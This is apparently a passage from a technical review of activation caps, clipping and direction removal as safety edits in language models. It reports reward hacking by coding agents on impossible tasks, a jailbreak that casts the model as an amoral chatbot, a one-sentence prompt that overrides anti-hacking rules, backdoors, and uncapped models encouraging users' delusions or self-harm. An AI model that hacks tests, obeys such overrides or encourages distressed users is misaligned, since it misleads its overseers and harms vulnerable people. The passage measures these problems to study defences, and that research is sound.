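Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model encouraged the belief, while the capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified signs of serious distress. These cases are some evidence beyond the benchmarks that the cap reduces harm, but they don't measure its side effects.

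Capping along the first principal component prevented fewer harmful answers than capping along the Assistant Axis in both models, and it lowered capability scores more, particularly in Qwen. However, Lu and colleagues ran this experiment with vLLM, a faster software library, and found that switching libraries by itself lowered scores by 2–3%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a cap. The results therefore support using the Assistant Axis for safety but don't establish which cap reduces capability more.

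### Why the floor costs so little on these tasks

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) found that default English answers in Qwen 3 32B had an average projection above the floor over layers 46 to 53. The cap would leave that average unchanged, but individual tokens vary around it, and many must fall below a floor that is so close. When such a cap does little harm to performance, the simplest explanation is that ordinary text is already on the allowed side and the edit rarely acts, but that can't be the whole explanation if many tokens fall below the floor.

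Suppose the projections of ordinary tokens are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The table compares two floors with an edit that sets every projection to the mean.

| Edit | Tokens moved | Average squared shift | Variance left along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor one σ below the mean | 16% | 0.08σ² | 75% |
| Floor at the mean | 50% | 0.5σ² | 34% |
| Hold at the mean | 100% | σ² | 0% |

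A floor at the mean raises the activations of half of all tokens, most of them only slightly, and removes about two-thirds of the variance along the axis. If benchmark scores hold up, these tasks probably don't depend on much of that variation, at least in the capped layers. This covers only one axis and a few tasks, and it may not hold for a direction that carries information the model needs to solve a problem.

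*Thinking Leakage* (2026) tries to suppress reasoning that continues when a model's separate reasoning stage is turned off. Adding a constant to the projection increased degenerate repetition, and holding the projection at one value for every token increased it more at the same dose. The paper attributes the difference to the token-to-token variation that the hold removed. A floor preserves the variation above its threshold, so it should avoid much of this problem unless nearly all tokens lie below the threshold.

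Adjusting an edit to each token doesn't always make it gentler. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a constant push to suppress a role-play persona, because an edit that depended on each token's projection over-steered the transformer it tested. The projection-dependent edit was not a floor, but the result is a reason not to assume that conditional edits are safer in general.

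### What the benchmarks leave out

The choice of tasks is another reason the cap did little harm to benchmark scores. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis. Technical questions, practical instructions, editing and other bounded tasks kept the model near the Assistant. Three of the four benchmarks consist mainly of requests like these, so they test the cap where it is least likely to take effect. Lu and colleagues included the fourth, EQ-Bench, because they suspected the cap might weaken social skills.

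The messages that moved models away from the Assistant included emotional disclosures, questions about the model's inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice. A floor would change the answers to these messages most, but none of the four benchmarks tests creative writing or role-play, which often require a voice other than the Assistant's.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives another reason to expect a loss there. It found SAE features that move a model from answering as the Assistant towards telling a story, and others that move it towards playing a role. Both kinds shift activations in the same direction along an axis built like the Assistant Axis, which suggests that stories and role-play partly rely on the same mechanisms. A floor on that axis would push against both, though this doesn't show how much worse the writing would get. In one replayed conversation, the capped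 Qwen still accepted the part of an insider-trading broker but refused the user's unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives.

The benchmarks also don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't measure over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant by addition, refusals of jailbreak prompts rose slightly in some models, though most answers engaged with the question and took it in a harmless direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that the refusal direction is nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen. A cap along the axis could still increase over-refusal, and only a test on harmless requests can show whether it does, because for the behaviours Ong and colleagues tested, a direction's cosine with refusal didn't predict its effect on refusals.

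### Ceilings, floors and addition on long coding tasks

The results so far compare a capped model with an unedited one, so they don't show whether a cap is better than additive steering. In October 2026, Meek and colleagues compared the two methods on reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B. They used tasks from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with corrupted tests that an honest solution can't pass. The model worked as an agent, writing and running code over up to 120 turns. Each transcript took about three hours to collect and contained roughly 80,000 tokens.

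They tried a ceiling because hacks seemed to follow short spikes in the projection onto the hacking direction, and a ceiling removes such spikes. In earlier transcripts, the highest recent projection predicted a hack better than the average did.

They tested three kinds of direction, all at layer 35 and on every reasoning token:

- The difference-of-averages direction described earlier, which separates hacking from declining to hack.
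- An optimised direction, which they trained to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. They trained one version with a ceiling in place and another with addition.
- A rules direction, which separates reasoning that cites a written list of anti-hacking rules from other reasoning. Here they used a floor, because the aim was to add something that was otherwise missing.

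Each setting had 60 runs on impossible tasks (30 tasks, each run twice) and 60 on the original, solvable versions. Entries in each table row follow the order of the settings, and all results are percentages of runs.

| Direction and edit | Settings | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Averages, ceiling | 0, −4, −8, −12, −16 | 10, 5, 3, 0, 0 | 67, 78, 72, 75, 85 | 75, 77, 77, 72, 73 |
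| Averages, addition | −2, −4, −6, −8 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 80, 88, 78, 77 | 72, 70, 77, 70 |
| Optimised, ceiling | −4, −8, −12 | 3, 2, 0 | 83, 75, 75 | 70, 63, 65 |
| Optimised, addition | 12, 16, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 88, 92, 95 | 77, 82, 72 |
| Rules, floor | 5, 10, 16.5 | 22, 20, 10 | 50, 62, 58 | 82, 78, 73 |
| Rules, addition | 8, 16 | 3, 3 | 80, 83 | 72, 68 |

Every edit except the floor reduced hacking sharply. Their effects on capability are much harder to tell apart, because the 90% confidence interval for the unedited solve rate of 75% runs from 65% to 83%, which covers nearly every other figure in the column. With the difference-of-averages direction, a ceiling of −8 and an addition of −2 both left 3% hacking. The ceiling solved 46 of the 60 original tasks and the addition solved 43, a difference too small to favor either method.

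Pooling the settings reduces the noise but doesn't give caps a consistent advantage. With the difference-of-averages direction, the solve rate on the original tasks was 75% for caps and 72% for addition. With the optimised directions, it was 66% for caps and 77% for addition. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit, because each version had its own trained direction. Meek and colleagues expected caps to disturb the model less, but the solve rates don't show a benefit from that.

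The table also shows that some runs on impossible tasks ended in neither a hack nor an honest submission, for example because the model never submitted anything. This happened in 13% of unedited runs, 25% of runs with the difference-of-averages ceiling at −12, and 32% of runs with the strongest floor, but only 5% of runs with the strongest optimised addition. An agent can therefore have a low hacking rate but fail to finish more often, which solve rates on ordinary tasks would not show.

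To compare the size of the edits, Meek and colleagues replayed five runs per setting and measured the average push per token, counting unmoved tokens as zero. They scaled each push by how much activations normally vary along the direction once the rest of the activation is fixed. This is a sensible measure of total disturbance, but it combines how many tokens move with how far they move, so moving one token in ten by 10 units counts the same as moving every token by 1. To judge how selective a ceiling is, we also need the share of tokens it moves. The lowest ceiling, −16, forces every token at least 16 units to the anti-hacking side, so unless most tokens are already there, it works more like a strong general push than a limit on spikes.

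The hacking direction also affected writing unrelated to code. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which answering a question honestly would have bad consequences for the protagonist. Averaged over six stories, protagonists lied 33% of the time without steering. Adding 16 units of the hacking direction raised this to 56%, and subtracting 16 lowered it to 27%. The experiment added or subtracted a fixed amount instead of applying a cap, so it doesn't measure a cap's side effects, but it suggests that a cap meant for a coding agent could change how characters behave in fiction.

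Putting the anti-hacking rules in the prompt reduced hacking to 2% with a solve rate of 77%, as good as most of the edits. Adding one sentence that told the model to disregard any such rules undid most of this improvement. Meek and colleagues see this as a reason to edit activations, which seems plausible, but they didn't test the edits against the same attack.

### Moving a threshold to other tasks

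A cap has to suit the activations it will be applied to, which vary by task. When Meek and colleagues moved from coding to 400 natural-language prompts that invite reward hacking, the distribution of activations changed, and they set aside 91 prompts to choose new thresholds and strengths. They raised the rules floor from at most 16.5 in the coding experiments to 40.

On the remaining 309 prompts, the unedited model hacked 42% of the time and gave degenerate answers 4% of the time. The strongest ceiling reduced hacking to 18% but raised degenerate answers to 8%. The best additions were 24 units, which gave 12% hacking and 6% degenerate answers, and 28 units, which gave 6% hacking and 11% degenerate answers. Addition therefore had a somewhat better trade-off here. The ceiling and these additions used new optimised directions, retrained with target answers suited to these prompts, but the directions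 for the two methods again came from separate training runs.

### Thresholds in other languages

In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues tested whether the Assistant Axis and its floor carry over from English to other languages. They rebuilt the axis in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using machine translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. They grouped the non-English languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, as a rough guide to how much training text each had.

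| Share of web pages | Languages | Average cosine with the English axis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 11 | 0.846 | Spanish 0.911, Chinese 0.621 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | Arabic, Korean, Hindi |
| Less than 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | Swahili 0.378 |

Two separate extractions in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between the Swahili and English axes. Chinese is an outlier for a language with so much web text, perhaps because a Chinese company trained the model and gave it a somewhat different persona in that language.

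Yoo and colleagues then projected each language's average default answer onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53 and subtracted the English floor. The result was positive for English and negative for all 30 other languages. Languages with less web text generally had lower projections (the rank correlation between projection and share of web pages was 0.83). Chinese came closest to the English position.

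For a language like Swahili, this undermines the main argument for a cap. The floor leaves the average English answer unchanged and acts on tokens below the floor, but it would raise the average Swahili answer. It would therefore act on most ordinary Swahili text and erase more of the variation along the axis. The push would also be partly irrelevant, because the cosine between the English and Swahili axes is 0.378. A shift of 10 units along the English axis moves the activation only 3.8 units along the Swahili axis and 9.3 units at right angles to it.

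Yoo and colleagues measured positions and didn't run the cap in other languages, so the effect on answers is less clear. They tested additive steering at layer 32 in nine languages, using a jailbreak that has the model play an amoral chatbot. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, averaged over these languages. A language's own axis worked only slightly better than the English one, and the largest statistically significant difference was 1.8 percentage points. When they steered away from the Assistant, the own-language axis produced 2.1 points more harmful answers on average. So the English direction seems usable in other languages despite the low cosines, and the threshold is the more serious problem.

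Lowering the floor for each language may not restore the trade-off seen in English. Yoo and colleagues also measured the distance between default answers and the harmful answers that the jailbreak produced. At layer 32, the average distance along the English axis was 12.7 units in the languages with the most web text, 10.6 in the middle group and 7.6 in the group with the least. Each average covers only two or three languages. If the pattern holds, a floor in low-resource languages has less room to stop harmful answers without affecting ordinary ones.

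Part of the mismatch may come from activation length, because a projection grows with length even if the direction stays the same. Average length at layer 32 ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. At a cosine of 0.2 with the axis, the projections would be about 25 for Greek and 37 for Chinese, so a floor of 30 would raise the Greek projection and leave the Chinese one unchanged, while a threshold on the cosine would apply to both or neither.

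Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use such a threshold while training a small add-on that makes a model describe its hidden behaviours. They compute a direction that separates coherent English from text that acts out an unusual style, and penalise activations whose cosine with it falls below a floor. They set the floor at the observed boundary between coherent and incoherent outputs rather than at a percentile of a mixed sample. A developer could set a safety cap the same way, using ordinary and harmful answers in each language. This would correct for differences in length, but would not solve the problem in languages where the two kinds of answer overlap.

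## Caps on the overall size of an activation

A norm cap shortens any activation longer than a set limit. It is the easiest hard limit to add to a model because it requires no labelled examples and no search for a direction. Its effects are less obvious, because each module in a modern language model discards the length of a vector before using it.

### What a norm cap changes

A norm cap barely changes the input to the next module. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes an activation's length as having little effect while the model runs, although it matters during training.

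But the model adds that module's update to a shorter vector. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the next module adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. The update is 10% of the stream's length and turns the stream by about 6 degrees. If a norm cap first cuts the stream to length 50, the same update is 20% of the stream's length and turns the stream by about 11 degrees.

The effect builds up over many layers. The table assumes 40 updates of length 10 (two per layer for 20 layers), all at right angles to the starting vector and to one another. The last column is the cosine between the final vector and the starting one, which measures how much the early content still contributes to the final vector's direction.

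| Edit | Final length | Cosine with the starting vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0.85 |
| One cap at 50, before the first update | 81 | 0.62 |
| Cap at 50 before the first update and after every update | 50 | 0.46 |

A norm cap therefore gives the model's later layers more influence and its earlier layers less. Real updates aren't all at right angles, and they would change as the stream's direction changed, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

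A norm cap on the last layer's output leaves the model's predictions practically unchanged, because that output is normalised again before the model converts it into predictions. But if a developer also adds a steering vector to the capped output, the cap makes the steering stronger. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one model, the stream just before the final normalisation had a length of about 1,640. A steering vector of length 164 would be 10% of that, but 20% of a stream capped at 820.

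Some models control activation length by design rather than capping it later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model whose stream after n updates is the sum of those updates divided by √n. This scaling shrinks each new update as well as the old stream, so every update keeps an equal weight in the total, whereas a norm cap shrinks only the old stream.

A model can probably tolerate a moderate change in these proportions, at least in one place. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) halved or doubled all the weights in one matrix of a middle MLP, and three models predicted text almost as well as before. Doubling that matrix roughly doubles the module's update, which is similar to halving the stream just before the module. But a norm cap changes the balance for every later module, so the result is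 only indirect support.

How much a cap lowers performance also depends on which tokens exceed it. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models writing out their reasoning with the same models answering directly. Activation norms were consistently larger during reasoning, especially in late layers. Words that structure an argument, such as "if" and "but", were among the tokens with the largest norms there. Suppressing tokens with large norms in these layers lowered performance more than suppressing random tokens. A norm cap set using short, simple answers could therefore act mostly on hard problems.

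Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 across layers between activation length and the strength of SAE features for reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between reasoning and direct answers at the same layer, because the residual stream usually grows with depth anyway.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few tokens have activations far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all of this length comes from a few entries of the activation vector, always the same ones in a given model. It defined a massive activation as an entry whose absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These entries usually appear on the first token, on punctuation, or on words with little meaning of their own.

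These tokens often serve as attention sinks. An attention head, one of several units working in parallel inside an attention module, gives each available token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. If no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two phenomena are connected in Llama and Qwen models:

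1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention modules apply the same transformation to it whatever the rest of the text says. This turns its vector towards a particular trigger direction.
2. In one or two early layers, the MLP responds to that direction with enormous values in a few coordinates.
3. The values persist in the residual stream because later modules add far less to those coordinates.
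4. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which the enormous values dominate. The other entries shrink almost to zero, so attention modules receive nearly the same vector for every text.
5. Many heads learn to use this constant vector as a default place to put their attention.
6. Near the end of the network, one or a few modules add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the enormous ones.

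In tests of seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. A norm cap set just above the norm of ordinary tokens' activations would therefore act on the first token of almost every prompt, harmful or not.

Element-wise clipping affects such a token differently because it limits each entry separately, replacing any value above c with c and any value below −c with −c. Suppose one entry is 3,000, and the others are all below 50 in size and together have a length of 50.

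| Edit | Large entry | Length of the rest | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Norm cap at 500 | 500 | 8 | 1 |
| Clip at 500 | 500 | 50 | 0.997 |
| Clip at 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.72 |

The norm cap would barely change the next module's input, while the clip at 50 changes it a lot. The clip at 500 also has a fairly mild effect, since the large entry still dominates. This suggests that a clip could remove most of a massive activation's size without destroying its function, as long as the threshold stays far above ordinary values.

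The norm cap could still cause an error later, when the model cancels the large value. The cancelling module reads a normalised vector, so it would add about −3,000 even to the capped value, leaving about −2,500 instead of roughly zero. This follows from the mechanism that Sun and colleagues describe, although they didn't test a norm cap. Exempting the first token and punctuation would avoid the problem.

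No single threshold suits every model. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 5,000 texts and found that 20 met the 2024 definition. The largest value was 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. A clip at 1,000 would leave the Qwen model unchanged but reduce the Gemma model's largest value by a factor of nearly 700. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B reached 35,328 while the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, reached 1,512. One model's maximum also rose during training, from 7,648 to 10,240, so a developer should measure it again after any further training.

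### Removing massive activations from a trained model

The 2024 work found that setting massive activations to zero severely damaged two Llama 2 models, while setting them to their average value did little harm. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They edited the layer where the massive activations first appeared and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table gives some of their results on Wikipedia text.

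| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Setting massive activations to their averages left perplexity unchanged in all six models. Owen and colleagues used separate averages for first tokens and other tokens, so the edit kept the difference between them. In some models, then, massive activations are essential, but their exact values hardly matter. They found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, and models in the same family differed greatly.

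Attention sinks explain only part of the damage. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median at every layer. The average attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama-3-8B but didn't fall in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m. All three models still became much worse at predicting text, as their cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token) rose from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1. Editing random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. These losses are too large to dismiss, although the test used only eight text sequences and edited the coordinates at every token, which is harsher than removing massive activations alone.

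In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which coordinates to remove. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions, then set some of the first token's coordinates to zero before the attention modules read them, in the layers after the massive activation appears. One method chose the coordinates with the largest values, another chose at random, and their own method, WeMask, chose those with the largest learned constants in the normalisation step. The scores are percentages of correct answers on physical common sense (PIQA), school science (ARC-Challenge) and questions that need several steps (StrategyQA).

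| Entries set to zero | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30 | 86.69 | 65.15 |
| Random | 56.02 | 57.52 | 53.67 |
| Largest values | 49.24 | 29.10 | 51.14 |
| Largest normalisation constants | 81.03 | 87.54 | 64.63 |

Removing the largest values left the model scoring close to chance, which is 50% on PIQA and about 25% on ARC-Challenge. Removing all of the first token's entries did about as much harm, giving 49.44% on PIQA and 29.66% on ARC-Challenge. WeMask did best when it removed between 10% and 50% of the coordinates, depending on the benchmark. If the other methods used the same proportions, as the description suggests, they removed hundreds of coordinates rather than a few. The experiment therefore shows that removing values by size can severely harm performance, but it doesn't show what clipping at a high threshold would do.

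WeMask's gains are all below one percentage point, and Shi and colleagues chose the proportion that worked best on each benchmark. It is unclear whether WeMask raised or lowered the StrategyQA score, because they give the unedited score as 65.15% in one comparison and 64.15% in others. On Llama-3.1-8B, WeMask slightly lowered all five scores, for example from 84.60% to 84.22% on PIQA.

WeMask may be harmless because it does not remove the massive activations. It removed 70% of the coordinates with little loss, whereas removing coordinates at random did severe damage. McClendon and colleagues found that large coordinates tend to have small normalisation constants in the models they studied. If this is also true of Qwen3-4B, removing the coordinates with the largest constants would mostly spare the massive activations. The result would then be evidence that the first token's other coordinates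 are dispensable, not that limiting its largest ones is beneficial.

In a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned for safety, WeMask also seemed to reduce over-refusal. Shi and colleagues applied it only at the first affected layer and tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Removing 70% of the coordinates raised the XSTest score from 66.2% to 74.0%, while the score on a test of harmful compliance fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7. Removing all of them raised the XSTest score further, to 79.8%, so the improvement may not depend on which coordinates are removed.

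### Limits present during training

A model trained with a limit can adapt to it. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and varied the normalisation. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Normalising each module's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation to 520 and improved perplexity slightly, to 9.8. Another version, which replaced normalisation with a function that squeezes each entry separately into a fixed range, had a largest activation of 153 and a perplexity of 10.0.

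Attention sinks survived in both versions, so massive activations are only one way to produce them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports that a different change to training also suppressed massive activations but kept the sinks. These models never came to depend on massive activations. LLaMA-2-7B had, and no later adjustment compensated when Owen and colleagues removed them.

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, tested clipping during training. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model whose MLPs used the squared ReLU. This function sets negative numbers to zero and squares positive ones, so it makes large values much larger. They clipped its output at 50 or 15, which limits values inside the MLP but not in the residual stream.

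| Clip | Largest range of values in any layer | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, three runs | 1,055, 249 and 178 | 3.251, 3.233 and 3.236 |
| At 50 | 50 | 3.236 |
| At 15 | 15 | 3.242 |

Clipping at 50 did no harm, and the loss was practically the same in all three runs. The loss at 15 was only 0.006 higher than at 50, a difference that could be noise because the unclipped runs differed from one another by up to 0.018. This is weak evidence for Shvetsov and colleagues' conclusion that clipping at 15 suppresses informative values. Adding a clip at 15 to the finished model might do much more harm, but this experiment didn't test that.

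Training with a norm cap would also change how the model learns. Normalisation weakens the gradient passing back through it in proportion to the vector's length. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this by removing large coordinates one at a time and finding that the product of vector size and gradient size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Halving a vector's length would therefore roughly double the gradient that reaches it. A developer who fine-tunes a model to recover from a norm cap might need to adjust the learning rate.

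### Clipping in image classifiers

Clipping was used earlier in image classifiers. ReAct, a 2021 method for recognising unfamiliar images, clips unusually large activations near the network's output because unfamiliar images tend to produce them. Other researchers have used clipping to weaken backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, and to limit the damage from hardware faults, where a single flipped bit can make an ordinary number enormous. In all these uses, an extreme value is a sign that something is wrong, so a threshold just above the normal range should have little effect on ordinary inputs.

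This reasoning doesn't apply to language models, where extreme values are part of normal operation. Shvetsov and colleagues measured the range of values inside the MLPs, or the equivalent layers, of six pretrained networks. The largest range in any layer was 9 to 12 times the median in the two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, and at most 4 times the median in the four vision models. Good results from clipping a vision network are therefore weak evidence that clipping a chat model is safe.

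Clipping can improve a model's accuracy when its design produces harmfully large activations. Shvetsov and colleagues trained an image classifier, MaxViT-Tiny, with ordinary ReLU and with squared ReLU. Squaring lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 62.4%. Clipping at 50 recovered most of the loss, but accuracy remained slightly lower than with unclipped ordinary ReLU.

### Norm caps as a safety measure

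There is almost no direct evidence on norm caps as a safety measure in chat models. The experiments above set coordinates to zero, clip values inside MLPs or change how a model trains. None measures how a cap on the length of the residual stream affects harmful answers, reasoning, calibration and over-refusal. The closest safety method may be *BarrierSteer* (2026), which uses classifiers trained on a model's activations to define a safe region and steers each token's activation towards it, without capping the activation's length.

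There is also little reason to expect a norm cap to be selective. If a harmful request moves an activation along some direction, shortening the vector leaves its cosine with that direction unchanged. The cap wouldn't undo an attack on the activations either. If an attacker adds a vector of length 1,000 to an activation of length 100, and the cap reduces the result to length 100, the activation still points almost entirely in the attacker's direction.

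## Removing a direction altogether

Unlike a norm cap, removing a direction changes only the projection p onto v, so it can target one behaviour. But it always sets p to zero, a value that ordinary text may never produce.

### Why zero is often the wrong target

In many models, activations cluster around an average vector μ that lies some distance from the origin, the point where every entry is zero. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared last-token activations for 169 demographic groups and found that their average was about 0.95 times as long as a typical one. The ratio would be close to 0 if the activations pointed in random directions and 1 if they all pointed the same way. These inputs probably resemble one another more than ordinary text does, so the figure may be unusually high. The offset also depends on the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*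 (2023) found that activations pointed in substantially similar directions in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but much less so in Llama 2.

The offset μ matters here only if the direction v overlaps with it. Finding v by subtracting one average from another cancels whatever the two sets of examples share, so v needn't point along μ. If μ has length 100 and its cosine with v is 0.02, which is typical for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the average projection onto v is 2, compared with 20 for a cosine of 0.2. Developers have to measure this overlap for each direction and layer.

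Suppose three tokens of ordinary text have projections of 19, 20 and 21, and a token in a harmful request has a projection of 26. The table compares removal with two other edits.

| Edit | Projections afterwards | Squared change, ordinary tokens | Squared change, harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1,202 | 676 |
| Holding p at the ordinary mean, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2 | 36 |
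| Ceiling at 21 | 19, 20, 21, 21 | 0 | 25 |

Removal and holding p at 20 erase exactly the same information, but removal disturbs ordinary text 601 times as much by the collateral-damage formula. In general, if ordinary projections have mean m and variance σ², holding them at a target t moves them by an average squared distance of

σ² + (m − t)².

Erasing the differences makes the first term unavoidable. The second term comes from choosing the wrong target and is zero when t = m.

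Zero can even be farther from ordinary text than harmful requests are. If ordinary text averages −20 along v and harmful requests average −14, removal sets every token's component along v to 0, which is 14 units beyond the harmful average. The edit then works like strong steering towards the behaviour it was meant to suppress.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm caused by replacing a value inside a model with a constant. The replacement deletes information that the model needed, which the paper calls deletion. It can also insert false information, called spoofing, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed anything in training. Li and Janson tested individual attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name.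 They replaced each component's output with zero, the mean, or the constant that kept predictions closest to the original model's. For the median component, this best constant caused 11% of the damage that zero caused and 33% of the damage that the mean caused. All three delete the same information, so spoofing accounted for about nine-tenths of the damage from zero and two-thirds of the damage from the mean.

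*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found that setting components to zero was too aggressive a way to switch them off when isolating the ones a task needs. Both results concern whole components, whose outputs have many entries, so the gap may be smaller for a single direction. They still suggest that the mean is a better default than zero, though not necessarily the best choice. The target for a single direction is one number, so a developer could try several values.

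### Erasing a concept with the least change

Researchers working on the closely related problem of concept erasure look for the smallest change to activations that makes a concept, such as the gender of the person in a text, undetectable.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier, which decides using a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to detect the concept. It then removes the directions the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. This can take many rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase parts of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

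"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, if and only if every category has the same average activation. Erasing a concept with two categories therefore only requires removing the difference between two averages, which lies along a single direction. For the 18 parts of speech, the paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

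LEACE is the least-change edit that makes the averages equal. For two categories whose averages differ along v, the formula reduces to

x = h − (w·(h − μ)) v, where w = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The edit moves the activation along v but uses a different vector, w, to calculate how far. In effect, LEACE replaces the activation's projection onto v with the best linear prediction of it from the rest of the activation.

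Suppose activations have two entries, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Let v = (1, 0) and μ = (20, 0). Then w = (1, −0.6). The table shows what three edits do to the activation (23, 2).

| Edit | New activation | Distance moved | Average squared distance over all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removal | (0, 2) | 23 | 401 |
| Setting p to its mean | (20, 2) | 3 | 1 |
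| LEACE | (21.2, 2) | 1.8 | 0.64 |

An activation whose second entry is 2 would on average have a first entry of 21.2, so LEACE leaves the first entry at that value. This keeps the parts of the activation consistent with one another, which should reduce spoofing. It also means LEACE is not a hard limit in the sense used for the other edits, because the projection still varies from token to token and could be extreme for an unusual input.

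Most of the improvement in this example comes from keeping the mean, and using the correlation adds a little more. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that plain direction removal is the same as LEACE when activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Real activations rarely satisfy either condition.

LEACE can erase a concept with little loss of accuracy on a task that doesn't depend on that concept. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier identified the person's profession 77.3% of the time, down from 79.3%. The gap between its accuracy for men and for women fell by more than half.

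Erasing information the model relies on has a different effect. Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several larger models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that equalises the same averages but doesn't preserve the mean or adjust for correlations. The figures are in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The last row gives the score for predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

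| Condition | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

SAL made all four models worse than a table of token frequencies. LEACE did less damage to each, though the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of keeping the mean from the benefit of using correlations. Removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing, so the number of dimensions removed is a poor predictor of the damage.

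When several layers are edited, a mean measured in the unedited model is no longer accurate from the second edited layer on. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the layers in order, applying each edit before measuring the next layer. A developer who sets projections to the ordinary mean at many layers would need to do the same.

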